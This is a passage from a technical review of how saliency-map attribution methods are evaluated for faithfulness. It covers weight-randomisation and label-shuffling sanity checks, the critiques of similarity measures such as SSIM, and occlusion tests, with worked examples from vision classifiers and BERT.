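The reproduction is less conclusive than a test on a photograph with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. If the question is about the shape of the small red object, the evidence for both "sphere" and "cube" is on that object, so a correct map could highlight it for either answer. Running LRP-z on the same pairs of answers would have shown how much the maps ought to differ, but Sixt and Landgraf report no such comparison. They also warn that the maps would stay the same if someone retrained the final layers on a new task. Switching between answers supports this for the last layer, where each answer has its own weights, but they did not retrain any layers to check it.

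For this network, a z-plus map is reasonable evidence of which object the question refers to. If the network answers "cube" when the object is a sphere, the map shows a developer that the network focused on the right object, but not why it answered "cube", because the map for "sphere" looks the same.

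## Testing maps by randomising the network's weights

CLEVR-XAI varies the question and keeps the network fixed. The weight randomisation test instead keeps the image and target class fixed, randomises some of the network's weights, and checks whether the map changes. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and for one that performs at chance, its maps cannot reveal what the trained network has learned.

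### The procedure

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two versions. The main one, cascading randomisation, starts at the output:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

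The other version, independent randomisation, randomises one layer at a time and leaves the trained weights in all the others. This isolates how much a map depends on that layer.

For ImageNet photographs, the researchers randomised a trained Inception v3 in 17 blocks. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2% of test images correctly and the fully connected one 98.7%. The researchers drew the random weights from a narrow normal distribution around zero, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

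During most of a cascade, the lower layers keep their weights and activations. In the notation $Cu$, where $C$ is the product of the lower layers' matrices and $u$ is the vector passed down from the layers above, the early steps change $u$ but not $C$. A method whose $C$ is close to rank 1 should therefore fail the test.

### What changed in 2018 and what did not

The first results appeared in a workshop paper. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level features from the lower layers, and that a network's architecture picks out such features even with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later the same year, replaced this broad claim with a different verdict for each method:

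| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of randomising from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the logit | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient, adds them up and drops negative values | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient without negative backward signals | Hardly any change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly any change |
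| Gradient times input | Gradient multiplied by pixel values | Picture stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient along a path, multiplied by the change in pixel values | Picture stays, signs change |

Independent randomisation gave a similar pattern. The result for Grad-CAM is less certain than it appears in the table, because its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as guided backpropagation's did. Critics later objected to the similarity measures and to the top-down order of randomisation, and Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the tasks in the study confound its results.

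### Why multiplying by the input keeps the picture

Integrated gradients comes from the 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt .$$

The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat at $x = 2$, so the plain gradient there gives a score of 0. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

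With a black baseline, the factor in front of the integral is the image itself. Suppose the network is random and the averaged gradient is pure noise, with an independent normal value at each pixel. If one pixel is ten times as bright as another, its score has the larger absolute value 94% of the time. A display of absolute values therefore shows the picture, even though each score is as likely to be positive as negative. Adebayo and colleagues checked this directly by multiplying ImageNet photographs by two unrelated random arrays, and the two products remained similar.

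On MNIST a second effect inflates the similarity. In their workshop paper *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) point out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black. Integrated gradients gives each of these pixels a score of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are, so they share the lowest rank in every unsigned map. If two maps have the same 80% of their pixels tied at zero and the other 20% in unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about 0.98.

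Sundararajan and Taly, who are two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, repeated the test on 50 digits with different choices of what to compare:

- With absolute values and all pixels, as in the workshop paper, the correlation stayed near 1.
- With absolute values but without the black pixels, it fell sharply as soon as the output layer was random, and levelled off near 0.4.
- With signs and all pixels, it fell to 0.

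The multiplication alone would produce the plateau in the second comparison. Multiplying the digits by random vectors and comparing the products gave an average correlation of 0.424. After randomisation, the maps seem to share only the shape of the digit with the trained network's map.

Integrated gradients therefore passes the test if the signs are kept. This is a modest defence, since a method that assigned signs at random would also reach a correlation of 0. Sundararajan and Taly state that they have not shown such methods to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper had not shown them to be untrustworthy. Their note covers one method and one dataset, but *Sanity Checks* compared maps with and without signs on ImageNet and found the same difference between them.

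For a user, how a map is displayed matters more than the correlation. In signed colours, parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative as the cascade went on, and the highlighted areas broke into fragments where the trained network's map had shown whole strokes. In absolute values, the "8" is visible both before and after randomisation. The scores sum to the difference between the logits for the image and the baseline. This sum approached zero as the network became random, but rescaling the map for display removes it.

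### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a network, yet its output can look like an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this resemblance to convolution. They analysed a network with one filter, a rectifier, and a sum over all locations, which is small enough that its gradient can be written down.

The effect appears even in a single row of pixels, such as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, with a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. Only the two neurons at the boundary have a value above zero. Each contributes +1 to the gradient of the pixel on its right and −1 to the gradient of the pixel on its left. Ignoring the ends of the row, the gradient map is 0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the edge. Another filter would give different numbers, but the scores could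 still vary only near an edge, because all neurons within a flat area are in the same state. This is true even if the filter has learned nothing.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks. They also erased everything except the edges from a photograph and recomputed the maps. The new maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph.

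The resemblance is a reason not to judge a map by whether it looks right. Someone who knows that the network answered "bird" will see the outline of a bird and take it as the reason for the answer, but an edge detector would have produced the same outline. The resemblance does not prove that a method ignores the network, because a gradient map can show edges and still change with the weights.

### A bug in the guided backpropagation result

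The original paper reported that randomising the weights, even down to the first layer, had no effect on guided backpropagation's maps. Sixt and colleagues got different maps when they repeated the experiment, and confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random.

In an erratum published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation is still invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but that randomising the lower layers distorts the map. They add that the map from a fully random network still looks very similar to the input image, and that the paper's overall findings stand.

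The corrected result fits the theory better than the original one did. According to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation recovers nearly the whole image when the filters are random and only part of it when they are trained. Replacing the trained filters in the lower layers with random ones should therefore make the map look more like the image.

In one medical example, an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age, the paper describes the guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one as virtually indistinguishable. This result calls for some caution because the comparison also randomises the lower layers, where the bug had its effect, and the erratum does not mention this example.

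### LRP and its relatives

Guided backpropagation was the only basic propagation rule that failed Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 tests. They also tested LRP on MNIST, but with the ε rule, which is nearly the same as gradient times input in a rectifier network. They did not test the z-plus rule.

Sixt and colleagues ran the test two years later, after a reviewer of an earlier paper had encouraged them to report it. They randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the last layer to the first and measured the SSIM between the maps before and after, on 200 ImageNet photographs. Deep Taylor Decomposition, excitation backprop, PatternAttribution, the z-plus rule and the usual settings of LRP-αβ failed, as did guided backpropagation, Deconvnet and RectGrad. For these methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation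 method that passed. The gradient methods, including LRP-z, also produced different maps.

Sixt and colleagues found the same two groups when they changed the target class, and these groups also match the measurements of how random relevance vectors align. Agreement among the three tests is stronger evidence than any one test alone, because each disturbs the backward pass differently. Changing the class replaces only the starting vector, the alignment test sends random vectors through a trained network, and the cascade replaces the weight matrices.

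With these methods, randomising the last layer sometimes visibly reversed the sign of the whole map. Under the z-plus rule, the backward pass starts from the logit, which a random output layer can make negative. Suppose three pixels have scores of 4, 2 and 1, summing to a logit of 7. If the new logit is −0.7 and the lower layers have lost rank, the scores become −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the first map is (1, 0.33, 0) and the second is its inverse, (0, 0.67, 1). A naive comparison would record a large change, even though only the sign and scale of the scores changed.

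Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each new map with both the original and its inverse, and kept the higher SSIM. This correction is justified because randomising the upper layers changes only the factor $\lambda$ in $\lambda c$, so the proportions between the pixels stay the same. PatternAttribution's maps also switched sign when the last layer was randomised.

Ignoring signs hides a real change in integrated gradients maps, because each pixel's sign varies separately, but keeping signs under the z-plus rule makes a complete reversal look like a real change. The signed rank correlation distinguishes the two cases because it equals −1 only for a complete reversal.

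Using LRP-z for the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ for the convolutional layers gave an intermediate result. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed how strong the maps were in different regions but did not change their fine structure. On ResNet-50, the mixture did not solve the problem, because that network averages over all locations just before its only fully connected layer.

### Object detectors and a transformer

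Later researchers applied the test to other kinds of network, and their findings show how much a method's result can depend on the architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised three detectors, which are networks that find objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. They compared guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image. The maps explained either the class of an object or one coordinate of its box.

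They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector and whether its texture had changed. A higher score means more sensitivity to the weights:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad did not change any score. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. For guided backpropagation, this is because EfficientDet-D0 has no rectifiers at which to discard negative signals, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient. Its good score there therefore does not test the rule that failed on Inception v3. In Faster R-CNN, the random networks' maps contained a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM even though the pattern had moved across the image.

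The study used only 15 images, and its conclusions are inconsistent. It reports in one passage that all the methods pass the weight randomisation test, but in the captions that Faster R-CNN fails it, and in the conclusion that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights. Some of the criteria measure the quality of the picture rather than how much it has changed. The results are a good reason to repeat the test for each new architecture, but they are a weak basis for ranking the detectors.

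Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, applied the test to a network they designed to be easy to explain. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. Their variant, the Hindered Transformer, restricts this mixing so that each logit is a sum of contributions from separate patches. These contributions form the map, so no backward pass is needed. The restriction lowers accuracy. The larger version classified 75.0% of ImageNet images correctly, against 81.1% for a comparable standard transformer.

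When Jeanneret and colleagues randomised the final classifier, the unsigned rank correlation with the original map fell below 0.5, and it stayed roughly level as they randomised further layers. The immediate fall is expected, because each patch's score is the product of the classifier's weights and a vector for that patch. A patch with a long vector will tend to get a large score under any weights, much as a bright pixel does under gradient times input, which may account for some of the remaining correlation. The researchers take the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the conclusion that the map depends on the classifier's weights.

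## How noise and preserved activations distort the randomisation test

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do badly in tests that randomise a network's weights but well in occlusion tests, which hide parts of the image. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues ran both tests on the same networks and found that the rankings conflict. They attributed the conflict mainly to faults in the randomisation test. Most of the six authors also worked on the original LRP paper.

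### Two tests with conflicting rankings

Binder and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged the results over the first 1,000 validation images. For the randomisation test, they ran the cascade from the output layer down, divided each map by the root mean square of its scores, and compared the maps using SSIM. The usual division by the largest score makes the comparison depend on one extreme pixel.

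The occlusion test keeps the trained network and changes the image:

1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
2. Find the patch with the highest average score in the attribution map, and replace it with the same patch from the blurred copy.
3. Record the softmax score, and repeat until 30 patches are blurred.

If the map highlights the pixels that the prediction depends on, the score should fall quickly. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels wide, so 30 non-overlapping patches cover about 4% or 13% of a 224×224 image.

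The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did better than guided backpropagation in the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat all three in the occlusion test.

Binder and colleagues argue that noise can make a map look sensitive to the weights. They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation intact, so even a correct map should change only partly.

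### Why a noisy map scores well

For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, the SSIM is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = b \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

Here $b$ compares the mean scores of the two patches and is at most 1, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores in a patch, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Only the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ reflects whether the two patches have the same pattern. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when it is zero, and is then at most

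$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

A method that ignores the network and fills each map with fresh uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 gets an almost perfect result on the randomisation test. Each map has a variance of 1/12, so with the customary $C_2 = 0.0009$ the bound is about 0.005.

The same network and image always give the same gradient map, but Binder and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients in rectifier networks statistically resemble noise. Suppose a map consists of a fixed picture, which the weights do not affect, plus noise that has four times the picture's variance and changes completely after randomisation. The second factor of the SSIM is then about 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A noise-free map whose picture changes enough to reduce its correlation with the original to 0.5 scores 0.5. Because lower similarity counts as better, the test ranks the first map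 higher, even though the weights affect only its noise.

Other similarity measures have the same problem. Unrelated maps have a rank correlation of about zero, which counts as the best result. Binder and colleagues also tried the mean squared difference between maps scaled to a root mean square of 1. This difference is 2 for uncorrelated maps with a mean of zero, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2. A value near 2 could mean that the map responded to the weights, that it was mostly noise, or both.

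Noise lowers the similarity between maps from before and after randomisation, so it cannot explain why a method's maps stay the same. The defence of guided backpropagation and LRP therefore depends on the claim that correct maps should stay partly the same.

### What the lower layers decide

We can write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If changing a pixel does not change $\phi(x)$, it cannot change $f(x)$ either, whatever $g$ is. A correct map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

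Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomised the rest five times, and computed maps with a mixture of LRP rules. The outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick stood out before and after randomisation, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed mostly blank. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which involves no class, showed similar structure.

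The argument is sound for pixels that the lower layers ignore, but it doesn't cover the rest. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, $\phi$ responds to both, and the layers above determine which of them supports "cat". The experiment is also ambiguous because, if the lower layers' matrix product is close to rank 1, the maps before and after randomisation and the map of the summed activations will all be nearly proportional, even if the correct maps differ.

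Skip connections preserve more than blank areas. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolution near the top of ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the old ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. When they separated the relevance by path, the part through the skip connection was practically unchanged, while the weaker part through the random weights changed a lot. A correct map should behave this way. If the skip connection contributes 8 to a logit and the weighted path contributes 2, changing the 2 to −1 lowers the logit from 10 to 7 and leaves most of the explanation unchanged.

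This defence is much weaker for cascading randomisation, which starts with the output layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tracked the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 during the test. Accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as the output layer was randomised. Skip connections still carry the old activations to the new output layer, but the network no longer makes its original decision.

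### Large activations and the Cauchy tail

The most general argument concerns large activations. Take a neuron whose inputs fall into two sets, $X_L$ and $X_S$, and suppose every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in $X_S$. Now draw the neuron's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. How likely is it that the small activations together contribute more than the large ones? Binder and colleagues give the answer as the tail of a Cauchy distribution,

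$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}},$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of activations in the sets. For $K = 5$ and sets of equal size, this is 6.3%. Strongly active neurons therefore tend to dominate the next layer even when its weights are random.

The theorem states this probability as an equality, but the proof in the supplement gives only an upper bound. The ratio of the two sums follows a Cauchy distribution with scale

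$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{x \in X_S} x^2}{\sum_{x \in X_L} x^2}} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The two sides are equal only if all the large activations are the same, all the small ones are the same, and each large activation is exactly $K$ times each small one. Otherwise the true probability is lower.

The theorem also contains a slip about signs. It describes the event that the large set's sum is positive and the small set's sum is at least as large, but the tail is the probability of the second condition given the first. Both conditions hold together half as often, in at most 3.1% of draws for the example. If we ignore signs and compare absolute contributions, the small set contributes at least as much as the large set in up to 12.6% of draws. These corrections do not overturn the conclusion that large activations usually dominate.

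The relative sizes of the sets matter more. With ten times as many small activations as large ones and $K = 5$, the bound rises to 18%. Binder and colleagues therefore estimated the probability from the activations of their three trained networks, comparing the top 5%, 10% and 15% of each layer with various fractions from the bottom. The probabilities were rather low. In some layers of ResNet-50 they were almost zero, because at least half of the activations were very close to zero.

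The link from activations to maps relies on a proof that some methods never give a smaller share of relevance to an input with a larger positive contribution. These methods include gradient times input, LRP-αβ and Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features). The proof covers inputs that feed a single neuron with positive relevance. For whole networks, the evidence is that the maps show the expected pattern.

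The argument explains why the same regions keep large scores, but not why the scores inside those regions should keep their signs or proportions. It fits the results for integrated gradients on handwritten digits, where randomisation scrambled the signs and left some of the emphasis on the digit, but it does not explain an SSIM close to 1. Zheng and colleagues present their test with only the smallest activations as evidence against this account. The test rules out large activations in the layer where the backward pass starts as the cause, but strongly active neurons further down could still attract the relevance.

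### Averaging away the noise

Hedström and colleagues call the weight randomisation test MPRT, for model parameter randomisation test, and propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT reduces the noise before comparing maps. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes a map for each copy with the trained and the randomised network, and compares the averages:

$$\rho\left( \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i \right).$$

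Here $e_i$ is a map from the trained network, $\hat e_i$ is the corresponding map from the randomised one, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues tried values of $N$ up to 300 and recommend 50, because the results changed little beyond that.

As Binder and colleagues' argument predicts, the correction raised similarity strongly for gradient-based methods and hardly changed it for guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule. But the largest gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues also point out that noise is arguably a property of the method itself. Averaging 50 maps in the test does not help a user who sees a single noisy one.

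Smooth MPRT also randomises from the input upwards, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, so that the strong activations of the trained lower layers are not preserved. Hedström and colleagues compared this order with randomisation from the output downwards in the original test. Accuracy fell equally fast in both, but the maps changed much more when randomisation started at the input. Maps from guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by the weights, now changed clearly.

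This change of order removes the part of the test that is most useful for measuring task sensitivity. Under the z-plus rule, if the lower layers have rank 1, the map is $\lambda c$, where $c$ depends on the image and the lower layers. Randomising those layers changes $c$ and therefore the map, even if the upper layers had no influence on it.

### Comparing complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and the layer-by-layer procedure. It computes one map from the trained network and one from a completely random network, and measures the relative increase in complexity:

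$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i .$$

The complexity $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores with $B = 100$ bins, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. A random network has a more uncertain output, so Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to produce a more complex map for it.

They compared ten methods and a random control on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks for digits and clothing. No method ranked first throughout. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original test's ranking. The random control ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below it in some settings.

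The entropy does not depend on where the relevance scores are in the image. If randomisation moved all the relevance from the cat to an equally large area on the dog, the histogram would be the same and the method would score zero. An increase in entropy is also hard to interpret, because guided backpropagation recovers nearly the whole image from a random network and only part of it from a trained one. Its map could therefore become more complex after randomisation because it looks more like the photograph.

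Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests themselves were. A good test should give stable results after minor disturbances to the input or the network, and different results after severe ones. One of the two new versions came first in all 16 comparisons, often by less than the standard deviation. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

### How later studies measure similarity

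Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT for satellite and aerial images, together with a test that compares maps for two classes. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as fragmented and lacking a unifying theory, and proposes a broader criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, which centres on how well an explanation aligns with its model.

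*Playing the network backward* omits the SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' critique. It reports the rank correlation of absolute scores and a comparison of local edge directions, both after full randomisation. Full randomisation removes the trained activations that would otherwise survive in the lower layers, but noisy attributions still do better in the test when similarity is measured by rank correlation, as they do with the SSIM.

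Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer that produces its own maps. After full randomisation, a map looked almost unchanged by cosine similarity (0.963), but the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A smooth map without negative scores can easily produce this combination. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores vary by about 20% around the same positive mean have a cosine similarity of about 0.96.

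### A yes-or-no check

In the published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues accept the test's principle that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour, and therefore the map. They object to using the similarity score for anything beyond checking whether randomisation has any effect. This limit is reasonable because a method with an SSIM of 0.2 is not necessarily better than one with 0.5. The difference could be noise or the correct preservation of unchanged features.

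Even a pass-or-fail result depends on which layers are randomised. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all their methods pass, including guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule, because all the maps changed to some degree. This shows only that each map depends on some of the weights. Testing whether a map depends on the layers that make the decision requires randomising only those layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) does this by randomising only the last three layers of VGG-16, and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic. A pass is still weak evidence because a method can pass and be uninformative in use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes.

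A map that hardly changes after randomisation is more informative than one that changes. Before treating it as a failure, one should check that the network's output changed, that the map doesn't differ only in overall sign or scale, and that the measure can detect changes in this kind of map.

### Whether the objections affect the rank-1 result

Neither the rank-1 theorem nor the two main measurements by Sixt and colleagues involve random weights. CSC sends random relevance vectors through a trained network, and their class test changes only the target logit. Objections to putting a trained network into an implausible state therefore do not apply to the theorem or the measurements.

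The noise objection applies to part of the class test, which uses the SSIM. For gradient methods, LRP-z and DeepLIFT, some of the difference the test found between classes may be noise, so the test does not show that their maps are right. But noise cannot explain why the converging rules gave almost identical maps for different classes.

Large activations are the same for every target class, so correct maps for "cat" and "dog" should arguably both highlight them. This would justify some similarity between the maps, but they should still preserve the difference between the two starting vectors, because a map of a logit should also reflect the output layer's weights for that class.

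### The occlusion test's unnatural images

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred test is imperfect too. A photograph with blurred squares is not a natural image, so the prediction may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because important evidence is missing. The result also depends on how one hides a patch. Blurring preserves the colours, so the picture looks less strange than it would with random pixels, but it changes an edge much more than a flat patch of sky. The test may therefore favour maps that follow edges, such as those from guided backpropagation, so an edge detector would have been a useful control.

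*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* addresses the problem of unnatural images by filling the hidden regions with plausible content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. An older variant, ROAR, retrains the network from scratch on the altered images. According to Sixt and colleagues, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did equally badly on ROAR, and worse than a random baseline. Guided backpropagation's advantage in Binder and colleagues' test therefore does not hold in every test that removes pixels. But ROAR evaluates retrained networks, so it does not directly measure what the original network relied on.

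Tests that remove features can also disagree with each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common criteria, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when one deletes the selected features, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when one keeps only those features. Suppose a cat's tail alone gives a score of 0.5, its ears and whiskers together give the full score of 1, and the ears or the whiskers alone give 0. The tail is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only the tail preserves half the score and keeping only the ears preserves none. The ears are better by comprehensiveness, because deleting them lowers the score by 0.5 and deleting the tail doesn't change it. The occlusion test resembles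 comprehensiveness, and its ranking is only one of several defensible ones.

This makes the original conflict less puzzling. Zheng and colleagues argue that high-scoring pixels in these maps activate many neurons, so removing them disrupts the decision. A map that outlines the main object can therefore do well in the occlusion test even if it would look the same with any weights in the upper layers.

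## Testing maps by changing the labels or the training task

A network with randomised weights no longer works as a classifier, which makes the weight test hard to interpret. An alternative is to compare two networks fully trained on different labels or tasks. If they rely on different parts of an image, their maps for that image should differ.

### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues motivate the label randomisation test with CT scans. If a map stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to the scans at random, it cannot explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they compared a network trained on the true labels with one that had memorised shuffled labels and did no better than guessing on new images. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that memorising shuffled labels takes a long time and needs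 specially chosen training settings.

For a handwritten 0, the gradient map and its SmoothGrad version changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM map broke into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation's map still covered most of the digit. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, many scores changed sign, but the 0 stayed visible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM as passing and the others, including Guided Grad-CAM, as failing.

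The textbook's standard, that a network trained on random labels "should return explanations without information", is too strict for digits. To memorise labels, a network has to tell the training images apart, and it can only use the strokes to do so because the background of an MNIST image is black. A correct map for this network would also lie on the digit, though it might emphasise different strokes. A visible 0 in the map is therefore weak evidence against a method, and a map that looks like noise is not necessarily correct.

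Passing this test, like passing the weight test, is weak evidence. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its method passes, which shows only that its maps depend on training.

### Removing the input from the map

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested how much of the surviving digit comes from multiplying by the pixel values. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, they computed integrated gradients with the factor $(x - x')$ and without it, which leaves only the averaged gradient. After training on shuffled MNIST labels, the full version still showed the digit, while the version without the factor looked random. They found the same contrast when they randomised the weights of an Inception network from the top down. From the third layer on, only the full version still showed the picture, and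 its SSIM with the original map was almost twice as high as that of the version without the factor.

They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify short texts as positive or negative in sentiment. Shuffling the labels and randomising the weights each changed BERT's maps, and the factor made little difference. BERT represents each token as a long vector, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of the vector's entries. Positive and negative scores largely cancel, and the vector has no visible structure like the outline of a bird.

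Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. Part of this contrast arises because they measured similarity with SSIM for images and with cosine similarity for text, and cosine similarity falls to about zero when the signs become random. When they used rank correlation, the typical value was close to zero for both. Their advice to compute a map with and without the multiplication, and see how much of the picture disappears, is still sound.

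### Which layers the shuffled labels change

A difference between the two networks' maps does not show which layers caused it, but several studies suggest that shuffled labels mainly affect the later layers. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on partly shuffled labels and measured how well each layer separated the classes. In VGG-16, the early layers still grouped images by their true class after training, and only the later layers regrouped them by the shuffled labels. Resetting the final few layers to their weights from earlier in training restored accuracy on new images.

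In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved for idealised data that training with random labels makes the first layer's filters align, on average, with the main directions in which the inputs vary. In experiments on real photographs, they saw this alignment with both random and true labels. Their explanation is that a patch of 3×3 pixels is nearly independent of the label.

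Even the upper layers of a network trained on shuffled labels may keep much of the data's original structure. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on fully shuffled labels, then used the true labels to build a simple classifier on one layer's activations. It correctly classified 95% of new MNIST digits from the last hidden layer of a fully connected network, and 69% of Fashion-MNIST images from a layer of a convolutional network. However, simple classifiers also do well on the raw pixels of these datasets, so the layers may only have preserved information that was already easy to extract.

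*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found contrary evidence by resetting individual layers of networks trained with 10% of labels wrong. Resetting the final layers had little effect on accuracy for the mislabelled examples. The paper concludes that memorisation is distributed across layers and that its location depends on the problem.

This disagreement affects how to interpret the label test, because a method that reflects only the lower layers will fail if memorisation occurs only in the upper layers, but can pass if it also occurs in the lower ones.

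### When a correct map and an uninformed one coincide

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the usual test images are too simple. They criticise the weight test, but the objection applies equally to shuffled labels. If an image contains only the object that defines its label, a correct map highlights that object, and a random network's map may highlight it too because the image contains nothing else. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network. MNIST is the extreme case, but many ImageNet photographs also show a single centred object.

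They express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task, the image, the network (trained or random) and the map. The task determines which images occur and what the trained network has learned, and the image and the network together determine the map. The task can therefore influence the map by two routes, through the network and through the image. To separate them, Yona and Greenfeld compare the trained and the random network within each task, then average over the tasks that could have produced the image:

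$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

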